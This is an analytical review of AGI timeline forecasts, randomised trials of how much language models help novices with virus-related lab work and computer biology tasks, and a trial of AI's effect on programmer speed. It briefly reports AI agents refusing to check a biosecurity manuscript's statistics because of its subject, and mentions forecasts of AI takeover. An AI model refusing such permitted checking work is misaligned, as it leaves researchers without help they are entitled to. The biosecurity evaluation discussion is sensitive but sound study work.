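Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answer gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that science continues undisrupted. More than 1,000 researchers answered the latest survey, in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't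 overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

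People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. The experts' answers put the condition at 80% and the chance by 2050 at 50% if it holds, which implies only about a 40% chance overall. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 on a straight line between the experts' dates. These estimates are rough because each figure is a median over different people's answers.

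The most recent date available from a forecasting platform is much earlier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They note that the platform's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

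The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives the earliest dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", which would let a company do without its human researchers too, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This implies an automated coder by about the same time, since a company that could do without its researchers could presumably already do without its programmers.

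| Who, and when they answered | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
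| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AI meets the platform's criteria | about 2033 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would give up its programmers before its AI | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would give up all its human researchers before its AI | 2027 |

The dates run from 2027 to 2116, and much of that spread comes from differences in the event being dated (middle column). Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: an AI system with a given ability exists, companies and the public use it widely, and the economy or national security changes measurably. American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity, so a computer scientist who says 2030 and an economist who says 2045 may both be right if they are dating different stages. The forecasts also differ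 in their assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that governments and companies don't slow AI down, whereas the panel's dates allow for a slowdown.

A single survey can contain two definitions of AGI. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute describes its AGI question as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is stricter than the 90th percentile used in the other definition, but it has no cost limit and does not require success in every occupation.

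### How the wording moves the answers

The definitions can't explain the 69 years between 2047 and 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. If anything, the date for occupations should be the earlier one. The question about occupations also didn't cover the time that companies take to adopt AI, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption.

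Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the cause, and that the gap "would seem to be a framing effect" insofar as the two terms refer to the same event. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that some respondents may expect society to reserve at least one job for humans. This is possible, but it would mean they ignored the instruction about feasibility. The order of the questions may also matter. Before answering the occupations version, respondents estimated when particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, which could have made them think of the jobs that are hardest to automate.

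The format of the question also affects the answers. The organisers asked some people for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the chance within a given number of years. Those asked for years gave earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate the effect of such framings at 10 to 15 years for one definition.

Analysts produced the survey's date of 2047 by fitting a smooth curve to each researcher's three answers and then combining the curves, so it is not the middle researcher's answer. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgment. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 11% within 20 and 25% within 50. An exponential curve, which assumes the same risk each year, matches these answers to within a percentage point and reaches 50% after 120 years. A lognormal curve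 matches them even better and reaches 50% after 153 years. The researcher gave no date for a 50% chance, so the 33-year difference comes from the analyst's choice of curve.

A dispute over the expert panel's first report, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), shows how easily a summary can change the meaning of a question. The panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. The organisers asked what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that the world was closest to each description. On average, panellists predicted 23% for the rapid one, which the report at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

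Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose Lena is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Omar thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both answer 23%, though Lena is sure that "rapid" will lose the vote. The institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, but the answers are still forecasts of what the panellists will think.

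### Separate forecasts, shared evidence

The AI Futures Project's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), contains a timeline model that can be worked by hand. It uses three numbers: how much AI speeds up programmers today, how long the gain above normal speed takes to double, and the speed-up at which a company would no longer need programmers. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 times, five months and 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of about May 2028.

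If AI makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast today, the gain has to grow from 0.2 to 19 and the date moves to about May 2029. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it moves to about November 2027. The model's assumptions are explicit, but the date depends mostly on inputs that the forecaster has to estimate.

Kokotajlo was struck that two other methods, which use METR's time horizons and the leading AI company's revenue, independently gave almost the same date. However, he chose the parameters for all three, and the data cover the same few companies. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

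The November forecasts are based mainly on a single estimate, by METR, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues used METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and concluded that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which matches 2 to the power 0.8. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the speed-up, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

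Others revised their dates after reading the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes new forecasts from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. A reviewer who counted these as three separate signals would count METR's report three times. The estimate is also imprecise. With the same 80% share, METR's plausible range implies a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times.

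There is a formula for how little such agreement adds. If n estimates each have a standard deviation s, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, the average has a standard deviation of

s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

The average of six independent estimates, each uncertain by two years, is uncertain by 0.8 years. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, the average is uncertain by 1.8 years, so the other five estimates add almost nothing to the first. The correlation between AGI forecasts is unknown but probably high, because the forecasters read the same benchmark results and react to the same product releases.

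Some disagreement remains even when people have the same evidence. Mowshowitz read the same report, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought that many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier.

### Two reviews of timeline work

In January 2023, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the main forecasts. It grouped them into models built from the details of AI development, models based on how often comparable efforts have succeeded, and plain judgments. Its staff then weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it. The detailed model they trusted most was Ajeya Cotra's, which uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation developers need, and then estimates when they will be able to afford it. Its median was 2052. The model based on past efforts that they trusted most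 had a median after 2100, and the judgment they trusted most, from a group of experienced forecasters, had a median of 2043.

The weights show readers how much the reviewers trusted each source, which an ordinary average would hide. But they were the reviewers' own judgments of other people's judgments. Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers, and there were no such questions for AGI. The models also became outdated quickly. According to Sarma and colleagues, analysts who put newer trends into models like Cotra's get central dates of around 2030.

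Sarma and colleagues' review covers more ground than Epoch's, but they state that it is not systematic. Much of the literature is on blogs, forums and forecasting platforms, so they chose sources from their own knowledge of the field, and they say a more systematic treatment would be valuable. Language models drafted most of the text, and some drafts cited papers that don't exist, but the researchers checked every reference.

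Some errors remain that a fixed form for recording each study's definition would probably have caught. Sarma and colleagues say the 2116 date requires economic deployment, although the survey asked only about feasibility. Their summary correctly describes the 2047 question as asking about machines that outperform humans at every task, but a later chapter gives it a much weaker definition from an older survey, in which AI only has to match a typical human in most professions.

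They also conclude that AGI dates have moved earlier across "multiple independent forecasting approaches", and that this strengthens the signal. The approaches use different procedures, but the people who answer surveys, trade on platforms and choose model inputs have watched the same AI systems improve, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the word "independent" suggests.

### Partial tests

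Some AGI predictions have already failed. The AI Forecast Ledger, a small anonymous website that grades prominent predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so they don't represent forecasters in general. The failures so far are also biased toward early dates, because a prediction of AGI for 2060 can be shown wrong today only if AGI has already arrived. Until it arrives, every predicted date that passes will have been too early.

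Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of older predictions, which found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the forecast. This suggests that the forecasts came more from habit than from calculation, although the data set was small.

Surveys of researchers have made the opposite mistake on some narrower questions, giving dates that were too late. The December 2024 round estimated that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts in the expert panel's 2025 survey gave a 30% chance or less that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The researchers were very wrong about a field close to their own, but this doesn't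 show that AGI will also come decades early, since AI might advance much faster in mathematics than in other work.

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains enough dated predictions to be graded as events unfold. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which the group considered the most likely year, though their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

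The scenario came out 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of its pace, those months would take 32, and the final stretch would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to November 2028. The grade depends heavily on the measure, however. The speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. The authors are also grading their own work, though Todd, an outsider, likewise counts *AI 2027* among the more accurate forecasts.

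A forecaster who uses all the evidence should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so a long run of moves in one direction suggests a slow response to the evidence. The researchers' median date for AI that can do every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, with ChatGPT's release in between, and the Metaculus date has moved about 37 years earlier over six years. The expert panel's average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose only slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity.

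Lifland has moved his dates both later and earlier. His median for AGI went from about 2031 in spring 2025 to 2035 that November, partly because of corrections to the group's model. A year later, he and his co-authors gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Revising a forecast is reasonable when the evidence changes, but swings this large show that any one of these medians is a weak guide to when AGI will arrive.

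Forecasters' accuracy on near-term AI progress hasn't yet shown whose AGI dates to trust. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people with early and late dates did about equally well. Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027 will soon provide a more direct test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes counting that prediction as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do things such as automating most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

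### Whether policy should use the dates

The case against using these dates is that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, a question's wording can move the answer by decades, and some medians have shifted by years within months. A simulation can also make a date look more scientific than the guesses behind it, as critics of *AI 2027* complained. A government that plans around 2047 or 2027 may therefore be relying on a date that reflects arbitrary choices of method.

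Sarma and colleagues accept much of this but still want governments to use forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, not as dates to optimise around. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and officials could likewise plan for early AGI. They could also decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. If METR's newest trend holds, AI will complete two-week tasks around March 2027, though only at a 50% success rate.

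People who publish dates reply that policymakers can't avoid assuming one. A ministry that starts a ten-year programme to train AI inspectors assumes it has ten years. If it never states that assumption, nobody can challenge it or notice when it turns out to be wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a similar reason for writing *AI 2027* in such detail, saying they found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague". Scenario planning doesn't remove the problem, because officials still have to decide which scenarios are likely enough to fund preparations for.

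The reply seems right, but it justifies only rough use of the numbers. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would avoid $20 billion of harm if AGI arrives by 2039. It is worth buying if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. The expert panel's answers imply a chance of about 20%, and the AI Futures Project's imply a far higher one, so people who disagree about the date by decades can agree on the precaution. But the two groups would give opposite advice on a decision that makes sense only if AGI is more likely than not by 2039, such as closing a medical school, and neither has a track record that could settle the disagreement.

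## Help from language models in the laboratory: a trial, its forecasts and the other studies

Researchers can measure how much AI helps a person with risky work, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast of when AGI will arrive. They give some people AI, withhold it from others, and compare how many succeed at a safe version of the task. The panels that estimated AI's help to cybercriminals had no such experiment to check their answers against. There is one in biology, and 77 people forecast its result before it came out.

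People worry that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. By 2025, AI was outscoring specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR by a co-author of the trial. But laboratory work also depends on skills that people learn by practice, and a written test can't measure whether a chatbot teaches them.

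### The trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

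Each participant worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks together resembled the laboratory work needed to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received the goals and access to a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, set in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone succeeded (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The risk ratio for AI against the internet alone is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

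The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is more informative about the absolute gain. A standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes the 22-point gain the team had planned for.

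In the secondary results, the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing and maintaining cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, those rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But attendance comes after random assignment, so the regular attendees in the two groups may differ.

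Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who fails an early step can't reach the later ones, so a small early lead carries over to later steps.

After seeing the results, the team chose a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, a kind of small meta-analysis within the trial. For the three core tasks, it estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.32. For a typical new task of the same kind, the estimate was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that AI helps at all. The alternative models the team tried gave similar pooled figures. The organisers write in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives them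 some confidence that there was no large effect. The pooled interval supports this if "large" means multiplying the success rate by more than about 2.6.

### What the forecasters expected

In August 2025, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete the core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median answers.

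| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. All three groups were too high on both figures.

Some of that could be chance, since the trial was small. The internet group's five successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 14%, which includes the superforecasters' 8% and the whole sample's 12%. The AI group's four out of 77 are compatible with about 2% to 13%, which excludes every median forecast for that group. So the forecasters as a whole had a defensible view of what beginners can do with the internet, but expected far too much from AI. The virologists also overestimated what beginners can do with the internet, perhaps because they find the work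 easy themselves.

The groups rank differently on how much AI multiplies success. The medians of the virologists, who were worst on everything else, imply that AI raises the success rate by a third, almost exactly matching the pooled model's ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling, and the whole sample's imply slightly more. The trial can't rule out any of these ratios. A policymaker who already had a good figure for unaided beginners and wanted only the multiplier might have done best with the virologists.

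The differences between the groups are large but noisy. The virologists' median for the AI group was 40%, against 20% for everybody else (p = 0.065). None of the four comparisons that Parry and colleagues report was significant at the usual 5% level. They also redrew the sample many times, and the order (superforecasters lowest, then biosecurity experts, then virologists) held in more than 75% of the redraws. They call the order robust, which seems too strong if it may have changed in nearly a quarter of the redraws.

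Individual scores give better evidence that the superforecasters were more accurate. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions, and the 15 most accurate people included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, there would be about a 2% chance of ten or more superforecasters in the top 15.

But this was one trial, and its numbers turned out low, so anyone who tends to forecast low would have done well on it. The same habit made superforecasters less accurate in the 2022 tournament, where they underestimated AI's progress. Parry and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion from a single result.

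Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### The other studies

AI helped beginners a great deal with biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI models were of the same generation as those in the Active Site trial. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI, and AI helped on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and the two groups scored about the same. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI's advantage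 would have been in finding that paper.

The abstract describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. The interval is based on fewer people than the total of 57 suggests, because the same ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar result for written plans. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds (2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus, compared with non-experts who used only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which again treats an odds ratio as a ratio of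 probabilities. If 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54% succeeded with AI, or 2.7 times as many.

According to Transformer, the institute has also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes AI as helping non-experts with lab work that was previously beyond them. The finding Transformer quotes doesn't contradict Active Site's result, because it doesn't compare novices who had AI with novices who didn't, and five of Active Site's participants succeeded without any AI. UK AISI writes that it hopes to release more of its laboratory findings. A reviewer can't pool a claim without success rates for both groups, but a panel that included the institute's staff could take account of what they saw.

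The only other laboratory comparison with published figures for beginners seems to be a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave a routine three-day procedure to ten employees with no laboratory experience. On the first attempt, three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would still occur about a quarter of the time. Specialists also stepped in when people got stuck, so success didn't depend on AI alone. It is unclear how many of the control group had succeeded after two attempts, because the paper reports three of five but the individual successes it describes add up to two.

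All the studies of trained people have tested written work. In 2024, RAND had teams plan hypothetical attacks with or without AI, and expert ratings of how workable the plans were did not differ significantly. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, answers were more accurate with AI by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was significant.

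The more recent results come mostly from system cards, in which companies report their tests of a new model. Anthropic reported in 2025 that PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virus protocol as those with the internet alone. In 2026 it reported average scores of 0.64 and 0.37 in a test of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 biologists, though the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own products, and it has reasons to want either result, since a model that helps more looks more dangerous but also more capable.

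| Study | People | AI | Result with AI, against the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | Mid-2025 models, filters off | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices in a laboratory | o1 | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at a computer | Mid-2025 models | Over 17% accuracy, against about 5% |
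| UK AISI | Non-experts writing protocols | Leading models | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| RAND, 2024 | Teams planning attacks | Public models of the time | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students, written answers | GPT-4 | Gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | PhD-level biologists writing protocols | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 times the score |
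| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists writing plans | Claude Mythos Preview | Score of 0.64, against 0.37 |

No newer public trial of beginners in a laboratory seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### What happens if someone averages them

Four of the studies of novices allow an odds ratio to be calculated. The odds ratio is 0.78 for the Active Site trial's main outcome, 6.0 for the first attempt at Los Alamos, 4.16 for Zhang's study and 4.7 for UK AISI's. The random-effects method from the first section combines these into a pooled odds ratio of 3.5, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 6.3.

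The average odds ratio of 3.5 would be badly wrong for a laboratory. Applied to the 6.6% of beginners who succeeded with the internet alone, it predicts that about 20% would succeed with AI, but the actual figure was 5.2%. The two studies done at a computer have 81% of the weight because they produced many more successes and so have narrower intervals. The average therefore mostly describes writing and answering questions.

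The standard heterogeneity test also gives only a weak sign that the four studies disagree. Q is 6.1, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and a value that high would occur by chance about 11% of the time. A reviewer who relied on the test would conclude that there was no significant heterogeneity, but the test has little power here because both laboratory studies are small. The prediction interval of 0.7 to 17 is a better warning, but it is too wide to be useful.

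This also allows a rough comparison between a synthesis and the forecasters. Suppose a reviewer had pooled the other three studies before the trial and known the internet group's actual success rate. The reviewer would have predicted a success rate of about 24% for the AI group. The forecasters' median was 27% and the superforecasters' was 16%, so the synthesis would have been about as wrong as the whole crowd and further off than the superforecasters, even with information the forecasters didn't have. No reviewer could have done this, because all three studies came out after the forecasts. But the comparison suggests that the forecasts and the synthesis rest on the same mistaken assumption, that help with writing and answering questions carries over to work at the bench.

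A better formula wouldn't repair the average, because the studies differ in what they measured:

- The outcomes range from a multiple-choice answer to eight weeks of physical work. Ratios also depend on how hard the task is without AI. Where 5% succeed unaided, AI can multiply success by up to 20, but where the unaided score is 0.37 out of 1, the most it can do is 2.7.
- The models run from GPT-4, which came out in 2023, to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. An average over them describes a model that nobody uses.
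- Some of Zhang's novices had worked on testing language models and writing prompts, whereas Active Site gave its participants a four-hour introduction. Yet in many of Zhang's tests the AI models still did better alone than the novices who were using them.
- Active Site turned the safety filters off. Zhang's participants faced the models' safeguards, though 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of having trouble with them. RAND's teams used public models, which sometimes refused to help.

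The evidence supports more modest claims, which differ by group. Two separate teams found that mid-2025 models multiplied beginners' odds of success at computer-based tasks by between four and five. In the laboratory, models of the same generation probably helped beginners somewhat with the steps along the way but did not greatly raise the share who finished. For trained biologists writing plans, GPT-4 made no detectable difference, while Anthropic's later tests found scores 1.7 to 2 times as high with AI. There seems to be no public trial of trained people in a laboratory, which is a serious gap because they start much closer to being dangerous. METR's post warns that these trials will be harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

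### A review of the literature, checked

An online review from mid-2026 summarises this literature. It is a narrative review, meaning its author searched widely but did not choose the studies by rules fixed in advance. Its general picture of large gains on computer tasks and small gains in laboratory work matches the papers, but several of its details don't.

The review wrongly states that no group in the Active Site trial completed all the core tasks. Nine people did, five without AI and four with it, and that comparison is the trial's main result. The review also states that AI significantly improved the cell task. That holds for the people who attended nearly every session, and for the time the task took, but among all 153 participants the difference in success narrowly missed significance. The review repeats the "4.16 times more accurate" from Zhang's abstract, and it omits UK AISI's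 result on protocols, although it cites the institute's report for other findings.

The author also miscounts the trials, referring to 11 when the summary table covers only nine studies. The table has 11 entries because the RAND and OpenAI studies each appear twice, under different levels of experience. Anyone tallying the table's arrows would count those two studies twice.

Neither trial can support the most consequential claim, that any help AI gives beginners in the laboratory is too small to be dangerous. One had ten participants, and the other would probably have missed a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because better tools and more practised users could get more out of the same models.

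Comparing each sentence with the paper it cites would catch most of these mistakes, but in this field that work is hard to automate. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes giving AI agents the manuscript of a much larger review, along with its sources, and asking them to check every statistic. Nearly every model eventually refused because of the subject, and Turner went back to rereading the draft by hand.

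### How fast the results age

The last session of the Active Site trial was on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. According to METR's post, four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants received some of them, but they had Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last week. By December 2026 the models in the trial were more than 15 months old. In roughly that time, the length of software task that AI can complete doubled about four times. Help with laboratory work may not have improved as quickly, but a trial of 2025 models is weak evidence about what a beginner could do today.

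The trial's own records give the best clue to how much has changed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. They looked at one of the core tasks, which starts with a planning step that needs only a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, only 29 people's final attempts used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those people succeeded.

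Twelve successes out of 56 is 21%, which suggests a lack of laboratory skill. Among the 29 people who had a workable plan, the rate is 41%, which points to bad plans, often based on wrong advice from the AI, as the cause of much of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed this task. That is probably too optimistic, because the people who found the right plan despite bad advice may also have been more skilled in the laboratory.

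Once they knew the result, the forecasters expected little change if the trial were repeated with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. This narrow range reflects agreement among forecasters who had seen the same result. It understates the uncertainty about a new trial, because one extra success moves the result by more than a percentage point. The forecasters also answered before the reanalysis came out.

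METR's post proposes a new trial about every six months, so that developers can check the conclusions they draw from faster written tests. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but a repeat could reuse much of the design. The cost is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since one written biology test that AI has since beaten cost an estimated $2.9 million. Until there are several trials, nobody can say how many points on a written test correspond to a given gain in laboratory performance. Turner and colleagues have a grant to study that question, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

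The result for the internet group should stay useful for longer than the result for the AI group, because it doesn't depend on which models are current. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many beginners could do this work without AI, and the virologists' median estimate of 30% was more than four times the trial's result of about 7%. Forecasters and panels can now start from that result instead of a guess, but the next trial will still need its own control group, since the people it recruits may already have learned laboratory skills from AI.

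## AI and programming speed: forecasts, a trial and its follow-up

Researchers have also run a randomised trial of how AI affects programming speed, and asked people to forecast the result. AI companies do much of their research by writing code, so estimates of how fast AI will speed up its own development often start from how much it speeds up programmers.

### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

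Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't improve the result just by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces, as it can in studies that count lines of code or finished tasks.

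Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own estimates, and the 19% figure adjusts for that.

Becker and colleagues had also collected forecasts. The table applies them to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
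|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | 39% shorter | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter | 62 minutes |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter | 76 minutes |
| The developers, after the study | 20% shorter | 80 minutes |
| Result of the trial | 19% longer | 119 minutes |

Every group got the direction wrong, so a forecast of no effect would have been more accurate than any of theirs, as it was for the nudge trials. The experts had read a detailed description of the study and could earn money for accuracy. The developers were otherwise good at judging their own work, and their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They specifically misjudged the effect of AI, and weeks of using it barely changed their minds.

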